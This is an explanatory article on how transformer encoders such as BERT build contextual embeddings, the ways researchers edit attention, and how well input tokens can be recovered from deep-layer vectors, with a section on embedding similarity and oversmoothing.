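# Identifiability of token embeddings in deep transformer encoders and the effect of editing attention

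## How an encoder builds contextual embeddings and what it means to edit attention

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a text and produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each word. At first, the vector represents only the word itself. Each layer then adds information from the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. Programs that classify texts, answer questions or search documents use these vectors.

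Attention carries information from one token to another, and researchers can change it through training. To reduce stereotyping, for example, Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, trained encoders further so that they would attend equally to different social groups. Researchers can also edit attention by hand while the network runs, without further training. The effect of such an edit may depend on the layer being edited. One argument is that edits near the top of a deep encoder achieve little because the vectors there are no longer "identifiable", a term that *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies to both the vectors and attention itself. Judging that argument requires knowing what a layer computes.

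### From words to input embeddings

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. In *BERT*, Devlin et al. (2018) trained the encoder half of the design on books and Wikipedia. BERT became the standard encoder for research, and the dimensions used here are those of its smaller version, BERT-base.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. (In an encoder for images, a token is a small patch of the picture.) BERT puts a special token, [CLS], before the text and another, [SEP], at the end of each sentence or passage. It then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a learned table. Attention alone is not sensitive to word order, so BERT adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. It also adds a third that marks which of two input passages the token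 belongs to. The sum of the three vectors is the input embedding.

Twelve layers follow, identical in structure but each with its own learned weights. Each layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers at every position, which is the contextual embedding of the token at that position for that layer.

### Inside one layer

Take the sentence "The river bank flooded", leave the special tokens aside, and follow the vector for "bank" through one layer.

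The layer begins with attention, which BERT-base splits among 12 heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's embedding by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the head compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token in the sentence, including "bank" itself. The attention score for each token is the dot product of the query and that token's key (the sum of their matching numbers multiplied together), divided by the square root of 64.

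The division keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the numbers in a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the vector length. For vectors of 64 numbers, the dot product has a typical size of 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1. They suspected that without this step, large scores would make the gradients of the softmax function, applied next, too small for training.

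The softmax turns scores into attention weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors of all tokens with these weights. For token i, with s for scores, a for weights and v for value vectors:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

headᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives the usual formula, in which d is the length of a query or key:

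Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Row i of the softmax matrix holds the attention weights from token i to the other tokens. Most edits to attention change some rows or columns of this matrix.

Each of the twelve heads produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these end to end into 768 numbers and multiplies them by another learned matrix, which lets the heads' results mix. A single head computes only one average per token, so with twelve heads the layer can draw on different words for different purposes.

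The layer adds this result to the old embedding of "bank" rather than replacing it, a step known as a residual connection. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the sum's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each.

A feed-forward block completes the layer. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, passes each through a simple non-linear function and shrinks the vector back to 768. Another residual connection and another normalisation follow. With e for the embedding that enters and e′ for the one that leaves:

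u = LayerNorm(e + Attention(e))

e′ = LayerNorm(u + FeedForward(u))

The feed-forward block and normalisation treat each position separately, so words can influence one another only through attention. Yet in each layer of BERT-base, the four sets of attention matrices hold only about 2.4 million parameters, compared with 4.7 million in the feed-forward block.

### Encoders and decoders

In an encoder, each token can attend to all the others, before and after it. In a decoder, such as a GPT-style chat model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which is necessary for generating text one word at a time. This restriction is itself an edit to attention. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. Their translation model used both an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder had additional attention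 layers that took their keys and values from the encoder.

The two designs also need different training. A decoder learns by predicting the next word. This would be trivial for an encoder, because information about that word could reach the position predicting it through the other positions. Devlin and colleagues instead selected 15 percent of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict them from the top-layer vectors. They replaced 80 percent of the selected tokens with a blank token and 10 percent with a random word, and left the remaining 10 percent unchanged.

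Much of the work on editing attention uses decoders. Its findings may not apply to encoders, but its definitions do, because a decoder's attention head is an ordinary head with some weights fixed at zero.

### Where the output comes from

The top layer still has one vector per token, but a task such as sorting reviews into good and bad needs a single answer. The model computes its final output from a set of embeddings called the read-out, of which three kinds are common.

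For classification, Devlin and colleagues used only the top-layer vector of [CLS]. For work on individual words, such as marking the names in a text or finding where an answer starts and ends in a passage, they used the vector of every token. A third option is to average all token vectors, which *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) does by default to represent whole sentences. On seven tests of sentence similarity, the averaged vectors of BERT without further training reached a mean rank correlation of 54.81 (out of 100) with human ratings, compared with 29.19 for the [CLS] vector. Devlin and colleagues had warned that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is trained further for a task.

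The read-out also determines which late edits can affect the output. Suppose a classifier uses only [CLS], and we change how "flooded" attends to "river" in layer 12, the last layer. The output cannot change, because no later layer can carry the difference from "flooded" to [CLS]. The same edit in layer 11 can affect the output, because [CLS] attends to "flooded" again in layer 12. If the classifier uses the average of all token vectors, the layer-12 edit does reach it, but in a 50-token text the altered vector makes up only a fiftieth of the average. A classifier that labels "flooded" itself receives the full change.

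### Four ways to edit attention

An attention edit is any direct change to the attention scores or weights. For example, when one head updates "bank" in "The river bank flooded", it might give the four tokens scores of 0, 1.39, 1.10 and 0.69, which are invented here to keep the arithmetic simple. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The table shows how different edits, most of them targeting "river", affect these weights.

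| Edit | The | river | bank | flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bias: add 1.10 to the score of "river" | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Scaling, weights: multiply the other three by 1/3, renormalise | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Scaling, scores: multiply the score of "river" by 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Masking: remove "river" | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
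| Replacement: each token draws only on itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replacement: a fixed average from other texts | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The simplest edit adds a constant, called a bias, to chosen attention scores before the softmax. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) does this for every token of an instruction to make a chat model follow it more closely. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, a bias of B multiplies a token's weight by e^B, so a bias of 1.10 roughly triples it. The other tokens lose weight but keep their proportions to one another.

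**Scaling** refers to two operations that behave differently. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) scales the weights after the softmax, multiplying the weight of every token outside a highlighted passage by a small factor and then renormalising. As Guardieiro and colleagues note, this is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the factor to those tokens' scores. It is therefore a bias, which is why the second and third rows of the table agree. With the factor of 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues used, "river" would receive 98.5 percent of the weight. They rejected adding a large constant to the highlighted tokens' weights because that makes the weights nearly equal and erases the head's preferences among those tokens. A bias added before the softmax preserves these preferences.

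Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, scale the scores instead, to find out which parts of an input a prediction depends on. They multiply a token's score by 0.1 and observe how the prediction shifts. This lowers the weight of "river" from 0.40 to 0.16. Even a factor of zero would leave a weight of 0.14, because e to the power 0 is 1, and only a score of minus infinity removes a token entirely. An edit meant to suppress a token can also raise its weight if the token's score is negative. Subtracting 2 from all four scores leaves the original weights unchanged but makes the score of "river" negative, and multiplying that score by 0.1 then raises its weight from 0.40 to 0.54.

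**Masking** a token sets its attention weight to zero and divides that weight among the other tokens. One can set the token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, or delete its weight afterwards and renormalise the rest. Both methods give the same row of attention weights. *Copying As Defense* (2026) uses the second in an image-editing model to cut one group of tokens off from another. Masking "river" in one head has much less effect than deleting the word from the sentence, because other heads still pass on its information and the embedding of "bank" may already contain some of it from an earlier layer.

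**Replacing weights by constants.** In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replace a head's attention weights with a fixed matrix, the average of that head's weights over a collection of texts. Every embedding still mixes in other words, but the proportions no longer depend on what the words are. They also try cruder constant matrices: one that gives nearby tokens more weight than distant ones, one that lets each token draw only on itself, and one of all zeros, which switches the head off.

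All four edits change the proportions in which the edited layer mixes its value vectors, but not the vectors themselves. The value vectors of every later layer change as a result. Editing the values is a different technique, which *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) treats separately.

The studies also differ widely in which layers and heads they edit. Guardieiro and colleagues add their bias in all layers and heads, and the main method of Deiseroth and colleagues also edits all of them. Zhang and colleagues select between 25 and 86 of the 1,024 heads in the language model LLaMA-7B, based on which ones helped in trials. In *Copying As Defense*, the edit starts at the first block and extends to progressively deeper ones. A large effect from any of these designs could come entirely from the early layers, so it cannot by itself show what attention does in late layers.

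### The claim under examination

The claim is that contextual embeddings are less identifiable in deep layers than in shallow ones, so changing attention in the last layers of a deep encoder does little.

The first half is a familiar observation. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), which compared vectors at successive depths with token embeddings, describes those from the eighth layer on as "less identifiable". The second half is an inference, from a property of the vectors to the effect of changing the weights that combine them. Whether it holds depends on what "identifiable" means, and the word covers at least four things:

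- Token identifiability: whether some mapping can recover the input word from its contextual embedding.
- Distinguishability: how far apart the embeddings of different tokens in the same text lie.
- Context mixing: how much of an embedding comes from tokens other than its own.
- Attention identifiability: whether a head's output determines its attention weights uniquely.

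## Token identifiability: can the input word be recovered from a deep embedding?

Brunner and colleagues turned token identifiability into a lookup test. Take "bank" in "The river bank flooded" again, and suppose we have only the vector that stands at its position after layer 12. A function g turns this vector into a guess at the input embedding of "bank". We then compare the guess with the input embeddings of all the tokens in the sentence and pick the nearest. If the nearest is "bank", the test has identified the token. With eᵢˡ for the embedding at position i after layer l, xᵢ for the input embedding at that position, and NN for the nearest neighbour among the input embeddings of the same text, the condition is:

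NN(gₗ(eᵢˡ)) = xᵢ

The token identifiability rate is the share of tokens that meet this condition. The definition requires only that a suitable g exists, but nobody can search through all possible functions, so Brunner and colleagues trained particular kinds of g on examples. The rate they report is a lower bound, since a better function could only raise it.

### Recovering tokens from BERT

They passed 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus through BERT-base as Devlin and colleagues released it. Each example is a pair of sentences, 58 tokens long on average, and the set contains 21,723 tokens. For every layer they trained a linear map (a 768 by 768 matrix) and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained each kind twice, once to minimise the cosine distance between guess and target, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors, and once to minimise the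 straight-line (L2) distance. No sentence appeared in both the training and the test data. As a baseline, they looked up the raw embedding without any training.

Random guessing would identify 1.7 percent of the tokens. The raw lookup works well up to about layer 4, then its accuracy falls roughly linearly. The trained maps lose much less accuracy. With cosine distance, the linear map still identifies 93 percent of tokens at layer 12, and the more flexible neural network does about equally well. Because cosine distance worked better than L2, Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT encodes token identity mainly in a vector's direction and less in its length. Two other datasets, with texts averaging 11 and 39 tokens, gave qualitatively the same results.

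The lookup chooses only among the tokens of one text, which makes the 93 percent less impressive. Picking one token out of 58 takes about 6 bits, while picking one out of BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15. The target is also the whole input embedding, including the position vector, so a map that recovered only the position would get a perfect score. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT lost much of its positional information after layer 3, and they conclude that position cannot be the only thing that keeps tokens identifiable. Some positional information probably does survive, though, since paraphrase pairs repeat many words and a strict reading of the measure requires the lookup to find the right copy.

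A further experiment tested each map on layers other than its own. The linear map from layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 identified 94 percent at its own layer and even more at almost every earlier layer. Residual connections may explain the difference. Because each layer adds to the old embedding, any signal of the word that survives to layer 12 was probably also present at layer 1, along with signals that later layers obscure. The layer 12 map can rely only on signals that last, so it also works on earlier layers, while the layer 1 map loses some of the signals it relies on when applied to later layers.

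### The odd last layer

Layer 12 does not fit the trend. Even the map from layer 11 suddenly does worse there. Brunner and colleagues suspect this is because BERT was trained to judge whether the second of two passages followed the first, as well as to predict masked words. It made this judgement from the top-layer [CLS] vector alone, so the task did not constrain the other top-layer vectors.

To check this, they took copies of BERT fine-tuned for two classification tasks that also use only [CLS]. They then matched each layer's raw embeddings to the nearest embeddings in the layer just below. Across the last layer, fine-tuning made this matching much less accurate by L2 distance but only a little less accurate by cosine distance. Training through [CLS] alone therefore changes the lengths of the last layer's vectors more than their directions.

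This is indirect support at best. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on the masked-word and passage tasks at once, so the masked-word task depended on the other top-layer vectors throughout training. Fine-tuning removes that dependence and may change the last layer more than the original training did. An encoder never trained on the passage task would be a better test.

One such encoder is RoBERTa, which was trained on the masked-word task but not the passage task. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) measured how well a linear map recovers tokens at each layer of RoBERTa-large and found a gradual decline from the first layer to the last. This pattern would be expected if the passage task caused the sudden drop in BERT. But RoBERTa-large is also a bigger model with different training data, and recovery still declines without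 the passage task.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

In a harder version of the test, every item in the vocabulary is a candidate. Conti and colleagues ran it in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, without training any map, on a BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. One reviewer wrote that somebody should be "ashamed" of taking money for the film. For some layers, the table lists the vocabulary items nearest to the embedding at the position of "ashamed", nearest first.

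| Layer | Nearest vocabulary items |
|---|---|
| Input | ashamed, embarrassed, proud, shame, afraid |
| 6 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, sorry, embarrassment |
| 9 | ashamed, [SEP], shame, embarrassed, bad |
| 10 | [SEP], ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | [SEP], [CLS], later, is, and |
| 12 | [SEP], 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

The word ranks first through layer 9 and second at layer 10, then drops off the list. At layer 12, a few words at other positions, such as "someone" and "please", are recovered correctly, but for a long run of positions the nearest item is "scenery", which does not occur in the review. Conti and colleagues conclude that one can no longer interpret the deeper embeddings through the input embeddings, and they attribute this partly to the fine-tuning.

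In the table, dozens of different words all land nearest to "scenery", most likely because their embeddings have moved in a common direction, which affects their distinguishability. A trained map can learn to ignore this shift, but a raw lookup cannot correct for it, so the table does not show that "ashamed" has disappeared from the vector. The table also covers only one review, and fine-tuning had just reshaped the model's last layer.

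The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the raw lookup fails because it is untrained, not because it has too many candidates, since their linear map also has to choose from the entire vocabulary. They trained the map on encyclopedia entries and tested it on news stories, film reviews, questions and chatbot answers, using the embeddings that feed a model's final layer. For RoBERTa-large, the token F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing tokens, was between 0.85 and 0.89 on the four kinds of text. The score varied more with length, from 0.90 on product reviews of under 100 tokens to 0.80 on restaurant and shop reviews of 300 to 800 tokens.

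So the same question, asked of the upper layers of broadly similar encoders, can get the answer "almost always" or "hardly ever":

| Test | Candidates | Map | Result near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues, BERT | Tokens of the same text | Linear, trained | 93 percent found |
| Wang and colleagues, RoBERTa-large | Whole vocabulary | Linear, trained | F1 of 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Conti and colleagues, fine-tuned BERT | Whole vocabulary | None | Mostly unrelated words in the one review shown |

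### Do encoders fall faster than decoders?

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared 25 models, including three encoders (two sizes of BERT and DeBERTa V3 large). At each layer they trained a classifier to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the accuracy of a linear classifier started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, most steeply in the encoders. A small non-linear classifier was slightly more accurate at most depths. Errors came mainly from rare words.

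Li and Subramani also ran a control in which they gave every word form an arbitrary label and trained the same classifiers to predict it. The classifiers did about as well on these labels as on the real ones, so they had probably memorised which form goes with which label and learned little about dictionary forms. That is a problem for a study of vocabulary knowledge but much less of one for token identifiability, because a classifier cannot predict an arbitrary label for "walked" unless it can recognise "walked" in the embedding.

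They also tested where in a layer the word's identity is kept. In BERT and several decoders, they trained classifiers on the outputs of the attention heads and compared them with classifiers trained on the full embedding, which includes what the residual connection carries forward. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 for the full embedding, so the residual connection carries most of the information about a word's identity. An attention edit doesn't change what that connection carries through the layer where the edit is made, because it alters only what the layer adds.

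Wang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large and a small encoder, DistilBERT, preserved more of the input than five larger decoders on most measures. In the decoder OPT, recovery rose from the lowest layer to a peak in the middle and then fell. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear recovery in decoders starts high, dips around the middle, partly returns and then worsens again near the top. Whether and how recovery declines with depth therefore depends on the model and the task it was trained for. All the encoders in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, so it remains unclear how newer ones such as ModernBERT behave.

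### Rebuilding the word near the top

Training an encoder to predict masked words favors having the word available in its top layer, where the prediction is made. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found signs of this. They trained six-layer transformers of the same design on the same text, but with three objectives: predicting the next word, predicting masked words and translating.

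For each layer they estimated the mutual information between a token and its embedding, which is how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the token. Estimating this directly for vectors of 512 numbers is impractical, so they collected five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped the embeddings at each layer into 10,000 clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster number. Information about the current token fell from layer to layer in the next-word model and fell more gradually in the translation model. In the masked-word model it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers.

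A second method gave nearly the same curves. Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of the words most easily confused with it, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They checked how many of an embedding's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

However, the information that returns in the top layers may not be about the input word. Voita and colleagues also looked at positions where they had replaced the original word with a random one, as BERT's training does with some tokens. Towards the top, information about the random word kept falling while information about the original word rose, because the upper layers were predicting which word belonged in that position. In ordinary text that is usually the word already there, so predicting it from context gives the same result as retaining it from the input. Some of BERT's 93 percent could come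 from such prediction, and the experiment by Brunner and colleagues cannot separate the two.

Voita and colleagues infer that the information regained near the top comes from other positions, because further processing of an embedding cannot restore what it has lost about its token, but attention can bring that information in from elsewhere. If so, late attention in these models helps restore token information. But the information might have been in the vector all along, in some form that a division into 10,000 clusters failed to capture, and the top layers might only have made it easier to detect.

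Neither BERT nor RoBERTa-large shows a similar recovery in the tests above. These models are two and four times as deep as the ones Voita and colleagues trained, and the measurement methods also differ, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

### Different texts, different vectors

A trained map can prove that information is present, but its failure cannot prove that the information is gone. Wang and colleagues put the first half of this into a formula. If P is the share of tokens recovered and |V| the size of the vocabulary, the average mutual information I between a token and the embeddings E of its text satisfies:

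I ≥ P · log(|V| − 1) − H(P)

Here H(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether a given recovery succeeds. The formula gives too many bits because it treats all vocabulary items as equally likely, which is far from true of real text. It also gives only a lower bound on the information, so when P is low, the embedding may contain more information than the formula shows.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) answered that question for decoders in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final vector at the last token, the only position in a decoder that can draw on the whole prompt. This means the function from prompt to vector is injective.

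The proof fixes the prompts and varies the model's parameters. For any two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the parameters are θ. Attention, the softmax, layer normalisation and smooth feed-forward functions are all real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve in a plane. Parameters chosen at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in such a set.

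The remaining step is to show that h is not zero everywhere, which takes only one example. If the two prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters that make the rest of the network contribute nothing, so the last vector reduces to the input embedding. If the prompts first differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. The two last vectors differ in both cases. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptional sets for all of them together still have measure zero.

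The result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps, provided the step size lies between 0 and 1. Each step is a real-analytic function of the parameters and is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero. It therefore cannot map a region of parameter space with positive volume into one of these exceptional sets, which have zero volume.

One can still force two prompts to collide, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same input vector. A more practical problem is that the proof assumes exact numbers, while computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia text, web pages, computer code and other sources and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about five billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest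 distance between any two prompts in five of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

For GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

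Much of the growth in these distances with depth comes from the vectors getting longer, so it is not in itself evidence that identifiability improves. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured the distance from each prompt's vector to its nearest neighbour in Llama 3 and Qwen models, focusing on the hardest 1 percent of cases. Both the distances and the lengths of the vectors increased from layer to layer. When divided by the average length, the distances stayed roughly constant, which suggests that depth neither merges different prompts nor pulls them further apart.

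von Strauss also worked out how much disturbance this separation can absorb. If the two closest vectors are a distance m apart, no disturbance that moves each vector by less than m/2 can make them coincide, while moving both to their midpoint does. Coarse rounding can exceed this limit. When he rounded the embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 8 bits per number, no two prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in deep layers. His rounding used one step size for a whole layer, set by the largest number in it, so a few extreme values could make it very coarse for all the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had rounded the model's weights and not its embeddings.

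### Recovering a prompt exactly

Nikolaou and colleagues also used the theorem to build a method for recovering prompts. It requires the model and the vectors at every position of one layer. In a decoder, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the method runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that vector. Once the first token is known, the same procedure finds the second, and so on to the end of the prompt. The method uses gradients to try promising candidates first.

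On GPT-2 Small, the method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits, the method also recovered every token and tried less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average. It was only slightly slower at deeper layers.

This procedure would fail on an encoder at the first step, because an encoder's first vector already depends on every later token. The theorem does not cover encoders either. Much of the argument seems to carry over, since attention in both directions is just as smooth as attention in one, and von Strauss remarks that the same reasoning applies to positions other than the last. But a proof for encoders would still require constructing parameter settings that give any two different texts different vectors.

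If every embedding at every layer determined the entire text, a function leading back to the input token would always exist. Under the literal definition, token identifiability would then be 100 percent at layer 12, just as at layer 1. Every other word in the text could also be recovered from the same embedding, even though Brunner and colleagues found neighbouring words much harder to recover than a token's own. All this would hold for a network with random parameters too. The experiments must therefore measure only how well a simple function can recover the word from the embedding.

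In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of different prompts remain distinct at every layer, and the smallest distance between them is greatest at the last layer. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct 16-token passages from the model's last-token vector alone, with a separate adapter for each of six layers. Reconstruction worked best at around layers 10 to 15 of 32 and less well after that, even though the representations remain distinct.

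For attention edits, whether a linear map can recover the input word is more relevant than whether any method can. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values as linear maps of the embeddings, so it can use only what a linear map can extract. It does not search through a vocabulary or run the model on candidate texts. In BERT, a linear map can still extract most of the input word at layer 12. This somewhat overstates what a single head can extract, because the map Brunner and colleagues used returns 768 numbers, while a head's value vector has only 64.

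## Distinguishability: how alike the embeddings of one text become

Distinguishability is the distance that remains between a text's embeddings. An embedding can lie very close to the others in its text even when a linear map can still recover its word. This probably happened to the words of the film review that all landed nearest to "scenery".

Researchers call a severe loss of distinguishability "oversmoothing", a term from graph neural networks, which update each node by mixing in its neighbours. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares the process to stirring paints of different colours, which first form swirls and then become a single colour. Attention also mixes the embeddings of a text's tokens in every layer, so one might expect them to become alike too.

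### Four measures

Write h₁ to hₙ for the embeddings of a text's n tokens at some layer, and m for their mean. The most common measure is the mean pairwise cosine, which Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, applied to BERT. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging it over all pairs of different tokens gives:

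CosSim = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

Theorists who study untrained networks use a variant called token correlation. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, define it as follows, where E is the average over random draws of the network's weights:

ρᵢⱼ = E[hᵢ · hⱼ] / √(E‖hᵢ‖² · E‖hⱼ‖²)

They then average ρ over all pairs. Because a trained network has only one set of weights, they use its actual embeddings, and the average is essentially the mean pairwise cosine.

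A third measure is the distance from the embeddings to the nearest matrix with identical rows, that is, to a text whose tokens all share one vector c:

D(H) = min over c of √(Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − c‖²) = √(Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − m‖²)

The best c is always the mean. Unlike the cosine, D depends on the embeddings' lengths. Halving every embedding halves D but leaves the angles unchanged. For this reason, *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) divides a similar distance by the size of the whole matrix when comparing layers.

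Effective rank, finally, estimates how many directions the embeddings occupy. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the matrix H give its extent along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and then:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

This measure equals 1 if the embeddings all lie along a single line and n if they extend equally in n directions. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, prefer it to the ordinary rank, which counts every direction equally, even one in which the embeddings barely extend.

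Identical embeddings have a cosine of 1, and embeddings with a cosine of 1 have an effective rank of 1, but neither statement holds in reverse. The vectors v and 3v have a cosine of 1 but are not identical, and the vectors v and −v have an effective rank of 1 but a cosine of −1.

### Adding the mean

Each embedding h can be written as m + d, where m is the mean of the text's embeddings and d is the token's own deviation from it. If a head attends equally to all tokens, and its value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged, its output is m at every position. The residual connection adds this to the old embedding, giving 2m + d. The new mean is 2m, so a second layer of the same kind gives 4m + d, and a third gives 8m + d.

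The table shows how the embeddings of a 50-token text change through these layers. To keep the numbers simple, m and every deviation start with length 1. The deviations start perpendicular to m and point as far apart as 50 vectors that sum to zero can.

| Layers | Embedding | Distance between two tokens | Distance after rescaling embeddings to length 1 | Mean cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
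| 0 | m + d | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 44 |
| 1 | 2m + d | 1.43 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 35 |
| 2 | 4m + d | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 23 |
| 3 | 8m + d | 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 12 |

The absolute distances between the tokens have not changed, but their cosine similarity is now close to 1 because their deviations have halved at each layer relative to the part that all tokens share. The ordinary rank is 50 throughout.

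BERT normalises its embeddings after every block, which keeps them at roughly the same length, so a relative loss becomes an absolute one. A linear map can still discard the direction of m and recover d exactly, so high similarity is compatible with the high token identifiability rate that Brunner and colleagues found. High similarity does matter for attention edits, because attention weights sum to one, and so changing them cannot alter the part that all tokens share.

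Subtracting m from every embedding removes the inflation but also makes the mean cosine useless. Deviations from a text's own mean always sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), or −0.02 for 50 tokens, whether the deviations are large or tiny. Two alternatives are to report the size of the deviations relative to m, or to subtract a mean taken over many texts, which removes what all texts have in common and leaves what the tokens of this text share.

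### Why unrelated words have similar vectors

Embeddings from one text may have a high cosine only because the model's embeddings are similar across all texts. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine between words drawn at random from different sentences. The average would be zero if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. In BERT and GPT-2 it was above zero at every layer and generally higher in the upper ones. This uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosine between two random words averaged almost 1.

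To correct for this, Ethayarajh took the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector of its sentence, and subtracted the average cosine between random pairs of words. By this adjusted measure, words in the same sentence became less alike in BERT's upper layers, except in the last.

The correction is flawed because a cosine with the mean is higher than a cosine between two words. If a ten-word sentence has embeddings of equal length, and its words are exactly as alike as random ones, the adjusted score should be zero. But when the pairwise cosine is 0.25, the average cosine with the sentence mean is 0.57, which gives a score of 0.32. When the pairwise cosine is 0.50, the score is 0.24. The score falls only because anisotropy has increased, which could explain at least part of the decline in BERT.

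Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to its source by calculating how much each dimension contributes to the cosine between two embeddings. They could do this because a cosine is a sum with one term for each of the 768 dimensions. They ran encyclopedia text through several models and compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens. The table gives the average cosine and the largest share of it that comes from a single dimension.

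| Layer | BERT: cosine | BERT: largest dimension | RoBERTa: cosine | RoBERTa: largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.07 | 16% | 0.14 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 79% | 0.63 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 78% | 0.67 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.68 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 82% | 0.69 | 70% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.70 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.75 | 66% |

Between the input and layer 11 of BERT, nearly all of the rise in similarity among a text's embeddings comes from one dimension. The other 767 dimensions together contribute about 0.06 at each point.

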